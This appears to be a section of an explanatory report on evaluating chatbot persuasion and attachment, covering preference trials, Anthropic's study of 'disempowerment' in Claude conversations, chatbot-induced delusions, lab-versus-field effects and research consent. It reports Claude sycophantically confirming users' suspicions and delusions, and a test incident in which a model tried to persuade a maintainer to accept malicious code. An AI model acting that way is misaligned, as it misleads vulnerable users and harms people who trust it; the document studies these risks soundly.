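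Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

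These trials show that chatbots can increase people's attachment to them, reliance on them and desire to use them more. None of the trials establishes that attached users are easier to persuade about anything else. Comparing attached users with unattached ones wouldn't settle the question, because trusting people may both attach and agree more easily.

To find out, the road-pricing evaluator could have people use a warm or a cool chatbot for a month, with neither chatbot mentioning road pricing. In the final week, a random half of each group would hear the case for the plan from their own chatbot, while the rest talked with theirs about cooking. If hearing the case changed people's views more in the warm group, the warm month had made them easier to persuade. Both chatbots should present the case in the same prepared words, because otherwise the warmth of the final conversation could explain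 the difference. Another group could hear the case from an unfamiliar warm chatbot, to show whether people were responding to their own chatbot or had come to trust AI more in general.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Experiments with consenting volunteers may miss the people whom chatbots affect most. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for these people in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had AI models rate each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions that should express their values.

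The most common severe risk, that of distorting beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The eight-week experiment on economic policy couldn't have detected influence on the subjects where this study found the most risk.

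The rates are rough. When the researchers compared the AI ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one step on a four-step scale, but that measure would count a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. False alarms could also inflate such low rates, as they can with rare manipulative cues. Wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05%.

In most of the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, users brought a suspicion or a hope and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude didn't invent anything, but it agreed too readily, and users then built on its answer and asked again. Persuasion experiments usually give the chatbot a position to argue for, so they don't test this kind of influence.

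Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe risks got more approval than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, probably because many of them had come back to complain.

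The approval ratings therefore failed in the cases an evaluator most needs to catch, because a person who has adopted a false belief thinks she has learned something and, unlike someone who regrets sending a message, doesn't know that anything went wrong. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whom an AI had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory likewise reported more trust in AI than people it had tried to talk out of one. The Claude ratings come only from users who chose to give them and apply to whole conversations, so they can't show that people preferred the misleading parts, but they do show that an evaluator shouldn't treat user satisfaction as evidence of fair influence.

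Users who seemed strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority were more likely to show signs of having adopted false beliefs or acted against their values. This is about as close as current evidence comes to linking attachment with changes in belief outside the laboratory. But it is only a correlation, and the same AI raters judged both the attachment and its apparent effects from the same conversation.

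### Stories of chatbot-induced belief

After long conversations with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they are prophets or that intelligence agencies are following them. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations about both beliefs, in which Claude responded to users' claims with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users thanked it for opening their eyes. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

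These cases resemble religious conversion more closely than any others in AI persuasion. They can involve long and intense contact, a bond with the speaker, and a new belief that reorganises how a person understands her life. People's accounts of them also have the same faults as conversion stories.

One problem with such stories is the lack of a comparison group. The public hears about the man who talked with a chatbot for weeks and came to think he was chosen by God, but not about people who had similar conversations and lost interest, or who developed similar beliefs without a chatbot. Someone becoming delusional may also seek out something that will always respond, in which case the delusion would explain the long conversations. The chatbot could still make things worse, but we can't tell how much from the story alone.

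The other is retelling. Believers describe how the chatbot revealed the truth to them, while people who have recovered, and their families, describe how it drove them mad. They all tell the story from what they now think, as members and former members of the Unification Church did. Some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted told it "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". They may have been right, but the messages had often gone badly, which gives people a reason to disown them. Someone whose AI-written apology saved her marriage would be much less likely to disown it.

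A transcript is better evidence than a memory because it preserves the order of events. Researchers can use it to check whether the user or the chatbot first suggested that her neighbours were spying on her, and whether her claims grew after the chatbot agreed. They still can't tell from it what she believed before she opened the app, or what she would have come to believe without the app.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking regular users about unusual beliefs every few months, but serious delusions are rare, so the study would have to be very large. If, hypothetically, one user in 1,000 developed a serious delusion each year, a study of 10,000 people would find only about ten cases in its first year. A company could do better with an experiment. When it has a new safeguard that makes its chatbot less likely to confirm delusions, it could give it to a random half of users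 first. If fewer people in that half then develop delusions, the chatbot's agreement was contributing to them.

### Do laboratory results overstate real influence?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, thinks experiments greatly overstate how persuasive AI is outside them, because participants volunteer their attention, while in everyday life a persuader has to win it. He cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

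The effect on everyone a campaign contacts depends on how many engage:

average effect = share who engage × effect on those who engage

If the road-pricing chatbot moved the people who answered it by 11 points, but only 1.7% of those contacted answered, average support across everyone contacted would rise by about 0.2 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both whether people answer and whether they are persuaded when it compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning. According to Simon, it found that a chatbot cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a transformative one.

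Tadepalli's evidence from the election result is weaker. He says Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Advertisements also can't answer objections as a chatbot can. Even the texting campaigns didn't test only persuasion, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

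He also points to covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained much of an audience. But OpenAI can only report those it catches, and a successful one might be harder to catch.

The sceptics accept that chatbots can persuade people who are listening, but they question how often people will listen. Kalla also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), in which chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included real donations and petition signatures, which makes it hard to dismiss the laboratory effects as politeness.

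For mass political persuasion, the sceptics currently have the better case. When the eight-week experiment let people use a chatbot much as they normally would, most of the effect disappeared. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot moved paid volunteers' opinion of road pricing by 11 points shouldn't claim that it will move a city's opinion by as much.

Their argument is much weaker where people seek the chatbot out. Someone who asks Claude every night whether her husband is a narcissist has already given it her attention, and a ten-minute experiment could easily understate its influence on her. A persuader also doesn't always need a large audience. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in its own testing in which an AI model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. If such an attempt works, it matters little that the model is unpersuasive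 on average.

### Privacy and consent

Researchers studying covert persuasion can't tell participants in advance exactly what the chatbot will do. But participants can still agree to use a research chatbot that may try to influence them in ways the researchers will explain later, whereas the Reddit users who unknowingly debated with AI hadn't agreed to anything. Researchers can also choose a subject on which a small change of opinion does little harm, tell participants everything at the end, and let them withdraw their data.

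Attachment makes consent harder, because a participant who agreed to a month of conversations with a chatbot may feel less free to stop once she thinks of it as a friend. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, discussed the study with them every week, and offered advice about relationships with AI at the end of the study. 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, but enjoyment is weak evidence that it did them no harm. It would be sensible for a person, rather than the chatbot, to ask participants periodically whether they want to continue.

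Researchers can't run some experiments, such as assigning a chatbot to convince vulnerable people that they are being followed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a partial workaround, which is to measure whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user. This can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anybody at risk, but simulated users are a poor guide to what real people would come to believe.

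Studying real conversations raises privacy concerns about who reads them. At Anthropic, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked mainly from summaries of groups of similar ones. This protected privacy, but it meant the researchers could examine only single conversations and couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. An evaluator who wants to trace a belief over months needs to link a person's conversations.

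Some users will agree to share their conversations and answer regular surveys, but people with the most intense or embarrassing relationships with a chatbot may be the least willing. Users' conversations are also full of details about family members and colleagues, who haven't agreed to have that information shared.
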